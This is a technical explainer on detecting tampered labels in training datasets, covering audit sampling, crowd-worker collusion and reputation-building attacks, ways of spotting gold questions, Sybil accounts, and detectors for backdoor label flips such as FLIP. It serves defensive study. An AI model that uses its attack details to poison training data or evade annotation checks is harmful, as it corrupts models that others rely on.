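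Estimating the error rate takes more checks than finding a single error. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, calculated that if 5% of the labels in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, checking 100 of them gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Checking 200 reduces it to 2.75. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of the publications that used human annotators reported an error rate, and that almost all of these estimates had very wide margins of error.

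Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, for owners who only need to decide whether to accept a batch. The auditor chooses an acceptable error rate and a higher, unacceptable one, then checks labels until there is enough evidence to accept or reject the batch. They tried this on CoNLL-2003, a text dataset with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, setting the two rates at 1% and 3%. Checking one sentence at a time and stopping as soon as possible took 92 checks on average, compared with 585 for a sample of fixed size. On a dataset of film reviews with 2% errors, between the two limits, the reduction was much smaller, from 682 checks to 462.

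This saves money on carelessly labelled batches but offers little protection against a careful attacker. A plan designed to pass batches with 1% errors will nearly always pass an otherwise clean batch in which 0.6% of the labels have been changed to plant a backdoor.

### Why one wrong label proves little

Real datasets contain many wrong labels that nobody planted. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has been the standard test of image classifiers for over a decade. Guo counts 11.1% of its 50,000 validation labels as wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues re-annotated the validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and put the figure at about 12%. CIFAR-10 is much cleaner. About 50 people voted on each of its test images, and the most common vote differed from the official label on 0.8% of the images.

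A random sample of 99 ImageNet validation labels would therefore contain about 11 wrong ones without any attack. Suppose an attacker raised the error rate from 11.1% to 14.1%. An auditor who knew the original rate exactly, and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm, would need to check about 730 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the attacker added only 0.3 percentage points, the auditor would need to check about 68,000 labels, more than the set contains. Careful labelling makes later tampering much easier to detect. If the original error rate were as low as CIFAR-10's, about 145 checks would give the same chance of detecting a 3-point increase.

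Nobody knows the honest error rate exactly. Two projects re-labelled the ImageNet validation set and arrived at different rates. In the project behind the 11.1% figure, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object. In the other, raters accepted or rejected classes proposed by a set of models, which gave an error rate of 15.7%. According to Guo, the two projects agree on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images.

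Checking labels is difficult partly because many photographs have no single right answer. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class and that 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, either label is defensible. An auditor should therefore write down what counts as a wrong label before the check begins, and the checker should label each item without seeing the existing label.

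Checking only the images that models get wrong is an efficient way to find labelling errors, but it badly inflates the estimate of how common they are, so that estimate has to come from a random sample. Among the ImageNet images that 66 different classifiers all misclassified, Guo found that 61% had wrong labels.

### Drawing the sample by label and by annotator

Attacks are easier to tell from honest mistakes when the flipped labels are concentrated. In Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat version of FLIP, almost all the flips carry the label "cat". They make up 3% of all training labels but 23% of the images labelled "cat", so if the auditor draws 12 images from that class, there is a 96% chance of getting at least one flip.

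The auditor can group images only by their current labels. Examining images labelled "dog" would reveal nothing, because the flipped ones are no longer in that group. Since the auditor doesn't know which class is under attack, they have to draw 12 images from each of the ten classes, 120 in all. For CIFAR-10 this is hardly better than a plain random sample of 120, which would include about 16 images labelled "cat".

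Sampling by class, known as stratified sampling, helps far more when the attacked label is rare. Suppose 200 images in a dataset of 50,000 are labelled "ambulance" and 100 of those labels are wrong. The wrong labels make up 0.2% of the dataset, so a reviewer would need to check 1,497 images at random for a 95% chance of finding one, but only five if the sample came from the images labelled "ambulance".

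A sample from each class also shows whether errors cluster. If the auditor flags any class with at least two wrong labels out of 12, the attacked "cat" class would be flagged about 80% of the time. At CIFAR-10's honest error rate, the chance of wrongly flagging a given class is about 0.4%, and the chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the ten classes is about 4%. At ImageNet's honest error rate, the auditor would wrongly flag about 39% of classes, and so would need larger samples and a stricter threshold.

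Finding the cluster may not reveal the whole attack. In the truck-to-deer version, checking 14 of the images labelled "deer" would probably expose the flips there, but re-labelling that whole class would still leave 291 flips under other labels.

The same arithmetic applies to annotators and batches. An annotator who supplied 200 of 50,000 labels and falsified half of them would be as hard to find in a random sample as the false ambulances, but checking five of that annotator's labels would probably expose the fraud. But an auditor can't check every combination of groups. With 100 annotators and ten classes there are 1,000 combinations, which would take 5,000 checks at five each. Attackers who know which groups the auditor uses can also spread their flips across several accounts or labels.

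### Planting known errors to test the review

An auditor can test how well a review catches wrong labels by flipping some labels already known to be correct, keeping the list secret and counting how many the reviewers report. This tests the review, whereas gold questions on crowd platforms test individual annotators. The auditor restores the correct labels afterwards, which is another reason to log every edit.

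Suppose reviewers check a whole dataset and catch 80 of 100 planted errors. They also find 40 other labels that prove to be wrong. If they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the dataset had about 40/0.8 = 50 real errors, and the review missed about ten of them.

That condition is hard to meet. If the auditor flips labels at random, many of the planted errors will be obvious, such as a truck labelled "frog", whereas an attacker can choose dogs that look like cats. The closest evidence of how much this matters comes from automatic audits. Dey and Islam let an attacker choose flips that one such audit would score as unsuspicious, and the audit found only 1.4% of them. An auditor who had measured a 90% catch rate with easy seeds and then faced 1,000 flips like these would find 14 and conclude that there were about 16. People judge images differently from a scoring program, so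 human reviewers might do much better than 1.4%, but the estimate would still be too low.

Harder seeds make the test more realistic. The auditor can flip labels between classes that people often confuse, use images on which earlier annotators disagreed, or run a published attack on the dataset and plant the flips it selects. The auditor should calculate the catch rate separately for easy and hard seeds and use the lower figure when deciding how many labels to check.

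### Filtering by origin

Records of origin also allow a test that does involve training models. It developed from an older method, Reject on Negative Impact, which excludes a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. One example seldom changes accuracy measurably, and testing each of 50,000 examples would require training a very large number of models.

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, applied the idea to groups of examples instead. They divided the training data by recorded source, such as the device that supplied it, trained a model with and without each group, and discarded a group if the model did better without it. With 100 annotators, this would take about 100 extra training runs.

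The method works best when the bad labels come from a few sources and noticeably lower accuracy on a correctly labelled test set. It is much weaker against backdoors, because an ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger that activates them. If 100 colluding accounts each contributed 15 of FLIP's 1,500 flipped labels, removing any one account would probably make no measurable difference.

Later researchers also worked backwards from known failures. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2), describes poison forensics as a technique for tracing a detected attack on a deployed model to the training examples responsible. Records of origin can then link those examples to an account or a batch. This comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it can show the owner which other labels to distrust.

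### What official guidance and the law ask for

The NIST taxonomy, which is not binding, describes targeted poisoning as "notoriously challenging to defend against" and suggests access controls, methods for cleaning and validating data, and ways to attest to a dataset's origin and integrity. It also states that attacks on overall accuracy usually show up in standard performance metrics, which is true only if the test labels are reliable.

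The guidance from NSA and its partners is also advisory but more specific about procedure. Owners should check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and sign it at that point. They should verify the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the database. The agencies also advise buyers to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contain nothing known to be compromised, though a supplier who has never looked for altered labels could sign such a certificate in good faith.

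They also suggest that slow changes in a model's performance point to natural drift in its inputs, and abrupt changes to an attack. This rule is risky for labels because a patient annotator can introduce false ones gradually.

The EU's AI Act imposes a legal duty, but only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that try to manipulate the training data. The paragraph doesn't prescribe any method, sample size or tolerable error rate. It opens by requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which leaves some doubt about how it applies to annotators the developer hired and authorised to write labels.

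These obligations do not apply yet. Under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

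## Checking annotators in a crowd

An owner can also check annotators against each other. If several annotators label every item (redundancy), the owner can combine their answers and see who often disagrees with the rest. This works well against careless annotators, but its effectiveness against those who plan together depends on how many there are, which items they label and how often they lie.

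### What a majority vote can absorb

Suppose five workers decide whether a photograph shows a truck or a car. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

If spammers who answer at random replace two of the five workers, the vote's accuracy falls to 82%. The vote is always right when all three honest workers are right (51.2% of items). When two are right (38.4%), it is wrong only if both spammers are wrong. When just one is right (9.6%), it is right only if both spammers are also right.

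If the two replacements instead collude and always vote for the wrong class, the majority is right only when all three honest workers are, and accuracy falls to 0.8³, or 51%. This drop is nearly four times as large as when the two accounts guess.

Adding more honest workers restores accuracy slowly. With two colluders on every item, a panel of seven is right 74% of the time and a panel of eleven is right 91% of the time, which is still worse than a panel of five honest workers. Colluders are hardest to outvote when there are only two classes, because every honest mistake adds a vote to their answer, whereas with ten classes honest mistakes are usually spread over several wrong labels.

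### The Dawid-Skene model

A plain vote gives every worker the same weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each worker is and weights the answers accordingly, without knowing any of the true labels. Their method is still the standard starting point for combining crowd labels.

The model describes each worker with a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the worker will choose each label for each true class. With two classes, the matrix depends only on α, the share of trucks the worker labels "truck", and β, the share of cars the worker labels "car". The share of trucks in the dataset is *p*.

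The difficulty is circular, since estimating α and β requires the true labels and estimating the true labels requires α and β. The model gets around this with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between the two estimates. It usually starts from the majority votes. The maximisation step treats the current guesses as correct and calculates each worker's α and β from them. The expectation step then uses these to recalculate the probability that each item is a truck:

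P(truck) = T / (T + C)

T starts at *p* and is multiplied once for each worker who labelled the item, by α if they answered "truck" and by 1 − α if they answered "car". C starts at 1 − *p* and is multiplied by β for each "car" and by 1 − β for each "truck". In the next maximisation step, an item with P(truck) = 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a truck and 0.3 of a car. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

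The method copes well with the two colluders who always lie, because such workers are as informative as workers who are always right, at least when there are only two classes. Suppose trucks and cars are equally common, the same five workers label thousands of photographs, and each round commits to its best guess for every item. The majority votes, which are right 51% of the time, agree with each honest worker on 71% of items and with each liar on 49%. The next round therefore gives the liars almost no weight, and its accuracy is 90%. The liars agree with only 10% of these better guesses, so their "car" now counts as strong evidence for "truck", and the round after that is 99% accurate.

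This recovery depends on the honest workers outnumbering the liars. Swapping the names of the two classes throughout would turn a crowd that is 80% right into one that is 80% wrong, and both versions would fit the answers equally well. The model starts from the majority votes and settles on the version closer to them.

The Dawid-Skene model also depends on workers making independent errors. Under that assumption, workers agree more often than chance only because their answers reflect the same true label, so colluders who agree on a false label look accurate. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) simulated 60 workers and three classes, with adversaries who gave the same wrong answer on half the items and the true answer on the rest. As the number of adversaries grew, the model's accuracy fell quickly to 50%, the accuracy expected if it had adopted all of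 the adversaries' answers. The accuracy of a plain majority vote declined more slowly.

### What agreement does and doesn't reveal

Researchers often report how consistently annotators answer as evidence of quality. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two workers agree, but it is misleading when one label is common. If two workers each mark 5% of photographs as "ambulance" at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

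κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the same two workers agreed on 95% of photographs, κ would be only 0.47. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to larger groups in which not everyone labels every item.

Both measure consistency, which colluders can produce at will. The table gives the expected agreement between pairs of workers in the truck-and-car task. Honest workers are right 80% of the time, while selective liars all mislabel the same 5% of items and answer the rest correctly.

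| Pair | Items on which they agree |
|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 68% |
| Honest worker and random spammer | 50% |
| Honest worker and constant liar | 20% |
| Two constant liars | 100% |
| Honest worker and selective liar | 77% |
| Two selective liars | 100% |

Ranking workers by their agreement with honest colleagues would put the selective liars at the top. The liars' perfect agreement with each other is a clue, but two excellent workers would also agree perfectly, and the liars can avoid the pattern by adding a few independent mistakes.

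### Gold questions and how workers can spot them

Crowd platforms also test workers with gold questions, hidden items whose answers the owner already has. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, describe the default settings on the platform Figure Eight. A worker first took a quiz of ten gold questions, then received pages with nine ordinary tasks and one gold question each. To stay on the job, they had to get at least 70% of the gold questions right.

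Such a test catches bots and careless workers but is too lenient to catch someone who lies selectively. In Checco and colleagues' example job, a worker could answer at most 19 gold questions. Someone who lied on a random 5% of items would get about one of them wrong and almost never fail the test. Like a golden dataset, gold questions also miss lies about any kind of image they don't include.

Workers who share information can also find out which questions are gold, because those questions appear more often than ordinary tasks. Good gold questions are expensive to write, so a job's owner reuses a small set. Suppose a job has 2,000 ordinary tasks, each shown to three workers, and 100 gold questions. If every worker completes the quiz and three further pages, each gold question will appear about 29 times, compared with three times for each ordinary task.

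Checco and colleagues designed a browser extension that exploits this difference. It turns every task on the page into a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server, without the worker's name or answers. The server groups nearly identical fingerprints, so changing a few words or numbers in a gold question doesn't disguise it. It then counts how often each question has appeared and estimates the probability that it is gold.

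They tested the idea on the logs of two real jobs in which crowd workers had classified sentences from political texts. Simulated workers spent time only on questions the extension flagged and guessed on any gold question it missed. Their average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above 70% throughout. In the first job, with fewer gold questions or fewer answers per ordinary question, workers eventually needed only a fifth of the original time because they could ignore eight questions out of ten. In the second job, workers saved about half their time and lost about 4% in accuracy.

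These results assume that every worker takes part. If only a tenth did, the time saved would be negligible. The tool was also meant to give workers some power against the people who monitor them. In a separate experiment with real workers, those who used it answered the flagged questions more carefully without neglecting the others, and overall quality rose. A saboteur could use the same flags to answer the gold questions correctly and lie on everything else.

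A larger gold set makes the attack harder. In a theoretical model of the attack, when gold questions made up more than 16% of the job and each worker had 30 questions, the probability of recognising a gold question was still below 20% after a quarter of the work. An owner could also retire each gold question once it had appeared as often as an ordinary one, but the 2,000-task job would then need about 960 gold questions instead of 100.

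Re-labelling a sample of each worker's answers afterwards may be cheaper, since workers can't recognise test items that the owner hasn't yet chosen. If ten of a worker's 200 answers are lies, checking 20 at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one.

### Workers who earn trust before they lie

Weighting workers by reliability gives an attacker a reason to label accurately at first. In the Dawid-Skene model with two classes, if workers are equally accurate on both, a vote from a worker who is 80% accurate multiplies the odds in favour of that worker's answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A vote from a worker who is 95% accurate multiplies them by 19. Two attackers with a reputation for 95% accuracy would therefore outvote four honest workers at 80%, because 19² = 361 is greater than 4⁴ = 256. If their false label wins, the attackers' reputation doesn't suffer, because the model treats that label as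 the truth.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, turned this into an optimisation problem. The attacker controls a few workers, knows which items they will receive and can see every honest answer. The attack maximises

number of items whose result changes + λ × sum of the attackers' estimated α and β

where λ sets how much the attacker values a good reputation. It alternates between running the Dawid-Skene model on the current answers and adjusting the attackers' answers, which it treats as fractions between 0 and 1 until the end. The attackers end up agreeing with honest workers where the result is secure and lying where it is close.

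The experiments used three sets of real crowd labels. In one, 64 workers had judged whether 2,134 photographed smiles showed real enjoyment. When attackers made up 27% of the workers, the attack changed the results for nearly half the photographs, while attackers who answered at random or always contradicted the consensus achieved little. Two attackers with 250 labels each changed more than 10% of the results. The attackers' estimated reliability was high compared with the honest workers'.

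The attack had far less effect on a set of 1,000 tweets with 20 honest labels each, where it changed at most about 2% of the results. The smiles had only about eight labels each and were probably also harder to judge. Miao and colleagues count every changed result as a success, including any that the attack corrected by accident, so these figures may overstate the errors.

*Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) removed the assumption that the attacker knows how the owner combines the answers. Its attack, SubPac, optimises against a substitute such as the Dawid-Skene model and relies on the false labels also working against other methods. It also lets the attackers choose which items to label, so they can target those on which honest workers disagree.

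Five attackers turned between 11% and 55% of the correct results into wrong ones, depending on the dataset, when averaged across eight methods of combining answers. These attacks were designed with probabilistic stand-ins. Each attacker labelled half of all the items, which on a dataset of 800 items meant 400 labels, compared with 49 from the average honest worker. A limit on labels per account would have stopped these attacks. The highest figure, 55%, came from a dataset with only three honest labels per item, where five attackers could outvote everyone else.

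Chen and colleagues also gave their attackers a ten-question gold test and state that the attackers scored higher than honest workers on average. This was true on two of the four datasets. On the other two, honest workers scored 84% and the attackers about 75%, which would still have passed Figure Eight's threshold.

The attack depends heavily on seeing other workers' answers. When the attackers could see the honest labels for only 30% of the items and labelled only those, they overturned fewer than 2% of the correct results on every dataset. Keeping workers' answers secret until a job closes is therefore an easy and useful precaution, although colluders could still guess which items are ambiguous.

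The same strategy works on numeric labels, such as star ratings or scores for chatbot answers. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) attacked a method that averages workers' scores, giving more weight to workers whose scores are usually close to the average. The attackers kept every score within the range of the honest ones, so none was an outlier, and didn't try to shift the averages of items where they had little chance of success.

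One of the datasets contained 700 texts that 38 workers had scored for emotion on a scale from −100 to 100. When attackers made up 10% of the workers, the average squared error on the targeted texts rose to 93.69. Its square root is about 9.7 points, a shift large enough to reorder similar texts but too small to turn a strongly positive score negative.

### Separating attackers from honest workers

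Fang and colleagues proposed two defences for numeric labels. The first sorts the scores for an item, divides them into a few groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of these averages. This limits the effect of a few extreme scores. The second measures how much the results would change without each worker, then removes the workers with the most influence. The second did better in the experiments, but the comparison was unfair because it was given the number of attackers. Both were tested only when most of the workers who labelled each targeted item were honest. Even then, when attackers made up 30% of the workers on a set of temperature forecasts, the first defence left a typical error of about 3.8 degrees.

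Traganitis and Giannakis look for attackers in the pattern of who agrees with whom. If honest workers make independent errors, their agreement rates depend only on their confusion matrices and on how common each class is. With *K* classes, the rate for any two honest workers can be written as

*v*₁ · *v*₂

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are lists of *K*² numbers, one list for each worker. Each honest worker's agreement rates with everyone else are therefore a mixture of at most *K*² basic patterns. Colluders agree with each other for another reason, so their rates don't fit. The method divides the workers into two groups on this basis, then takes either the larger group or the group containing one worker the owner trusts to be the honest one. It doesn't discard the other group's answers but combines them into a single vote.

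With one trusted worker, the method still worked in many tests where adversaries were the majority. But those tests favored the method, since the simulated adversaries in the experiments on real datasets gave false answers on 50% or 90% of the items. When adversaries in the synthetic data imitated honest workers and lied on only a small share of items, the method put everyone into one group and detected none of them.

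The method also assumes that adversaries haven't seen the honest workers' answers, so it doesn't cover the attacks by Miao, Chen and their colleagues. For a task with *K* classes, it needs more than *K*² honest workers, which means at least five for two classes, 101 for ten, and over a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that an owner can get good results even when most workers are dishonest, provided the owner rates a few items personally. Some input of this kind is necessary because a dishonest majority can copy the honest workers' behaviour exactly but apply it to the wrong items, making it impossible to tell from the answers alone which group is honest.

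Their method, a form of peer prediction, selects the best items from a collection. To use it on labels, an owner could ask workers to rate whether each existing label is correct. The method has two stages:

1. It estimates which items each worker would rank highest, including items the worker never saw. It does this by looking for rankings that many workers share. Every worker can endorse only the same limited number of items, so a spammer who praises half the collection gains no extra influence.
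2. The owner rates a random sample after the workers have finished. The method keeps the workers whose estimated rankings best match these ratings and selects the items they favour.

This works because honest workers roughly agree with each other and so form one large group. If they make up at least a tenth of the workforce, there can be at most ten separate groups of that size, and the owner can tell which is best with a few ratings of their own.

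The amount of work doesn't grow with the size of the collection, but it can be very large. Let *h* be the share of honest workers, *b* the share of items to keep and *e* the acceptable loss in average quality. In the proof, the number of ratings each worker must supply is proportional to 1/(*b* *h*³ *e*⁴). With *h* and *b* at one half and *e* at 0.1, this comes to 160,000 before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is probably higher than necessary. The owner must supply far fewer ratings, in the hundreds for the same values and again before any constant.

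The guarantee also covers only the average quality of the selected items. An attacker who corrupted 0.6% of the labels, as in the smaller FLIP backdoor, could stay within almost any realistic allowance. Lowering *e* from 0.1 to 0.006 would multiply the required ratings per worker by about 77,000.

### Many accounts, one source

All of these methods count accounts, and one person may control several, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. An owner or platform can look for accounts that share a payment method, device or IP address, or are always active at the same times. Requiring proof of identity makes new accounts harder to create, but an attacker can still buy accounts from real people.

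Matching answers, especially wrong ones, can also reveal Sybil accounts. Suppose two independent workers sort the same 200 images into ten classes, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine classes, they should make the same mistake on about one image. Two accounts that submit one person's answers would make the same mistake on about 40. The comparison requires reliable labels for those images. Some images also mislead everyone in the same way, so the owner should check whether other pairs of workers share the same mistakes. This method can't detect a selective liar who avoids having two accounts label the same item.

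Automated workers cause similar trouble. Pei, Mayer and colleagues (2020) recall that in August 2018, psychology researchers noticed a sudden rise in poor survey responses on Mechanical Turk and feared that bots were responsible. Those responses stood out because they were poor, but some workers now use language models, whose answers are more plausible and harder to notice.

If several workers consult the same model, their errors are no longer independent, even if the workers have never met and mean no harm. Suppose the model and each worker are right 80% of the time. If two of the five workers copy the model's answer, the majority's accuracy falls from 94% to 90%. If three copy it, the vote always matches the model, and accuracy is 80%. A model that is right 95% of the time would improve the results, but the owner would be paying five workers for one model's answer.

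Neither agreement measures nor the Dawid-Skene model would reveal that workers are taking their answers from the same AI model, because both count matching answers as a sign of quality. The workers would also pass any gold test that the AI model answers correctly. The owner can run the most popular AI models on the same items and see which workers repeat the models' unusual mistakes. The problem affects security as well as quality, because anyone who had tampered with a widely used model could decide the vote without controlling any worker accounts.

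### When attackers are the majority on the items that matter

Attackers need to outnumber honest workers only on the items they want to change, and they can label everything else honestly. Most of the methods above were not designed for this kind of attack.

| Method | What it relies on | What happens if attackers are the majority on their targets but rare elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | An honest majority on each item | It returns the false label |
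| Dawid-Skene | Independent errors and mostly honest workers | It usually returns the false label and still rates the attackers as reliable |
| Gold questions | Attackers who can't recognise them | They catch attackers only if the gold set includes the kind of item under attack |
| Median of group averages (Fang and colleagues) | An honest majority on each item | It follows the attackers' scores |
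| Agreement patterns (Traganitis and Giannakis) | Attackers who lie often and haven't seen honest answers | It may put everyone in one group |
| Peer prediction (Steinhardt and colleagues) | Enough honest workers and a sample rated by the owner | Average quality stays high, but the targets can remain among the selected items |
| Sybil checks | Traces that link the accounts | They can work whatever the attackers' share, if the accounts left traces |

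Keeping colluders from concentrating on the same items is therefore more effective. Suppose colluders hold 10% of the accounts and the platform assigns five random workers to each item. At least three of the five will be colluders on only 0.86% of items. If the colluders wanted to change the labels of 1,500 particular items, they would have a majority on about 13.

If workers can pick their own items, three accounts are enough to take over all 1,500. A limit of 100 labels per account would raise that to 45. Random assignment and a limit on volume need no statistical model of the workers, and they protect even against attackers with perfect reputations, but not against a vendor that controls the assignments and most of the accounts.

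## Scoring individual labels for signs of tampering

Someone who downloads or buys a finished dataset often gets one label per item and no record of who supplied it, so the only evidence of tampering is in the inputs and labels themselves. An auditor can use a program to score how suspicious each label is, then re-check or delete the labels that score highest. Researchers designed most of these scores to find honest mistakes, and the scores are much less dependable against deliberate flips.

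### Training loss and margin

The simplest score is the training loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the labeled class. If a photograph is labeled "car" and the network gives that class a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9. At 0.9, the loss is only 0.1. Training already calculates this loss, so using it as a score takes almost no extra computation.

A high loss can also mean that the image is hard. Suppose a network gives a blurred picture a probability of 0.1 for each of ten classes. It gives a sharp photograph of a truck, labelled "car", 0.1 for "car" and 0.89 for "truck". Both labels have a loss of 2.3, but only the truck's is probably wrong. The logit margin tells the two apart:

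margin = highest score among the other classes − score of the labelled class

These are the network's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities. The margin is 0 for the blurred picture and 2.2 for the truck.

Both measures depend on when in training they are taken. Networks tend to learn the patterns that most labels share before they memorise exceptions, so a wrong label might have a loss of 3.9 early in training and 0.05 at the end. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared 25 ways of scoring labels. The most reliable method averaged each image's probabilities over all passes through the data and then took the margin, which preserves some of the early evidence.

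### Confident learning

Another way to avoid memorisation is to score each image with a model that never trained on it. The auditor divides the dataset into, say, five parts and trains five models, each of which leaves out one part and then predicts the labels of that part. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, turned such predictions into a method that is now a standard way to find label errors. It sets a threshold for each class *j*:

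*t_j* = average probability of class *j* among the images labelled *j*

An image labeled as another class counts as a likely *j* if its probability for *j* reaches *t_j*. If the image meets the thresholds for several classes, the method picks the most probable of them.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for "truck" and 0.6 for "car". An image labelled "car" with a truck probability of 0.85 counts as a mislabelled truck. An image labelled "truck" with probabilities of 0.55 for "car" and 0.4 for "truck" doesn't count as an error, even though "car" has the higher probability. Separate thresholds allow for a model that is more confident about some classes than others.

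The method also counts how many images labelled *i* seem to belong to *j*. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles carried the label "projectile". A crude attack on one pair of classes might produce an unusually large count.

The theory behind the method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, so every dog image is equally likely to be mislabeled "cat". An attacker who chooses which dog images to mislabel violates this assumption. Leaving an image out of training also protects less against an attack than against random mistakes, because the model has still trained on similar mislabeled dog images and may therefore classify the omitted one as a cat.

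The thresholds can also be too cautious. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) found that confident learning flagged 42.3% of the mislabelled images, compared with 84.7% for the paper's own Bayesian method. About the same share of each method's flagged labels were wrong. Confident learning often ranked the labels about as well as the Bayesian method did, so much of the gap came from its choice of threshold.

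### Neighbours and class centres

A network represents each image as a list of numbers, its features, and similar images usually have similar features. An auditor can therefore check whether an image's label matches those of the images closest to it:

neighbour disagreement = neighbours with a different label / *k*

where *k* is the number of neighbours examined. If 14 of the 20 nearest neighbours of an image labelled "cat" have other labels, its score is 14/20 = 0.7. A natural rule is to flag every label that more than half of the neighbours contradict.

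With 20 neighbours, the score can take only 21 values, so many images tie. Concentrated flips are also hard to find this way, because dog images mislabelled "cat" make each other look normal when they lie close together.

The centre-distance score compares an image with whole classes instead. The auditor averages the features of all images with a given label to get the centre of that class, then calculates

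similarity to the nearest centre − similarity to the centre of the labelled class

An image with a similarity of 0.8 to the dog centre and 0.5 to the cat centre scores 0.3 when labelled "cat" and 0 when labelled "dog".

The centres are calculated using the suspect labels, so dog images relabelled as cats pull the cat centre towards the dogs. Dey and Islam reduce this effect by dropping the 20% of each class furthest from its centre and recalculating the centre. In their dog-to-cat attack, about 23% of the images labelled "cat" are flips, so some would remain even if every dropped image were a flip. But the true cats still heavily outnumber them, and an average over thousands of images is harder to distort than a small neighbourhood.

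### Looking for a second group inside a class

Three defences against backdoors look for a smaller, separate group among all the images with the same label, rather than measuring how well each image fits its label.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, trained a network on the suspect data and examined the features of one labelled class at a time. Their method subtracts the class average *m* from each image's features *f*, finds the direction *v* along which the results vary most, and scores each image as

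((*f* − *m*) · *v*)²

Suppose 1,000 images carry the label "deer". Along *v*, 900 real deer lie close to 0 and 100 trucks lie close to 5, so the average is 0.5. The deer score about 0.25 and the trucks about 20. The auditor then estimates the largest number of false labels there could be and removes 1.5 times that many images, starting with the highest scores. If they expect at most 100 false labels, they delete 150 images: the 100 trucks and 50 deer.

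Tran and colleagues proved that this kind of separation works if the averages of the two groups, μ₁ and μ₂, are far enough apart:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here ε is the share of false labels in the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group. The proof requires a gap of about 7.7σ if 10% of the labels are false, and about 24.5σ if 1% are. The method may work with smaller gaps, but the formula shows why a small group of flips is harder to find.

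Activation clustering divides each labelled class into two clusters and treats one, usually the smaller, as suspect. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by estimating how the genuine images vary, using statistics that a few outliers can't distort much, and rescaling the features to even out that variation. A group of poisoned images then stands out more clearly.

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* tested all three defenses against FLIP. With 1,500 flipped labels and the wave-pattern trigger, attack success was still 86.3% after activation clustering and 79.4% after spectral signatures, but only 1.7% after SPECTRE. Two of FLIP's creators had also helped create SPECTRE, so it matters that Dey and Islam later got a similar result with their own version.

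These methods have had mixed results on other backdoors. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that uses altered images. For most pairs of classes, spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images, even when the method was given the right class and marked 135 of that class's 800 images for removal. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that SPECTRE worked in some cases, including one on pictures of house numbers, but failed to separate poisoned images from clean ones on CIFAR-10.

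### Results on errors nobody planted

Recent comparisons of label-error detectors mostly don't test deliberate attacks. Pickler and colleagues ran 17 tests on images and tabular data, some with randomly flipped labels and others with mistakes found in real datasets. In each test, the auditor checked as many labels as there were wrong ones. The score was the share of wrong labels missed, so a perfect method would score zero.

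| Dataset and source of the errors | Labels that are wrong | Missed by final training loss | Missed by margin on averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random flips to any class | 20% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, random flips from each class to one other | 20% | 13.3% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, human annotators | 9% | 33.9% | 23.4% |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 38% | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N, real errors | 19% | 43.8% | 35.1% |

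Real errors were much harder to find than random flips. Flipping labels from each class to one other class comes closest to a targeted attack, but it affects every class and chooses images at random, whereas FLIP selects its images. On these flips, every version of confident learning that used predictions for images left out of training missed at least 23% of the errors. Leaving images out also made the margin score less accurate. When averaged over training, the score missed 18.7% of the errors instead of 8.3%.

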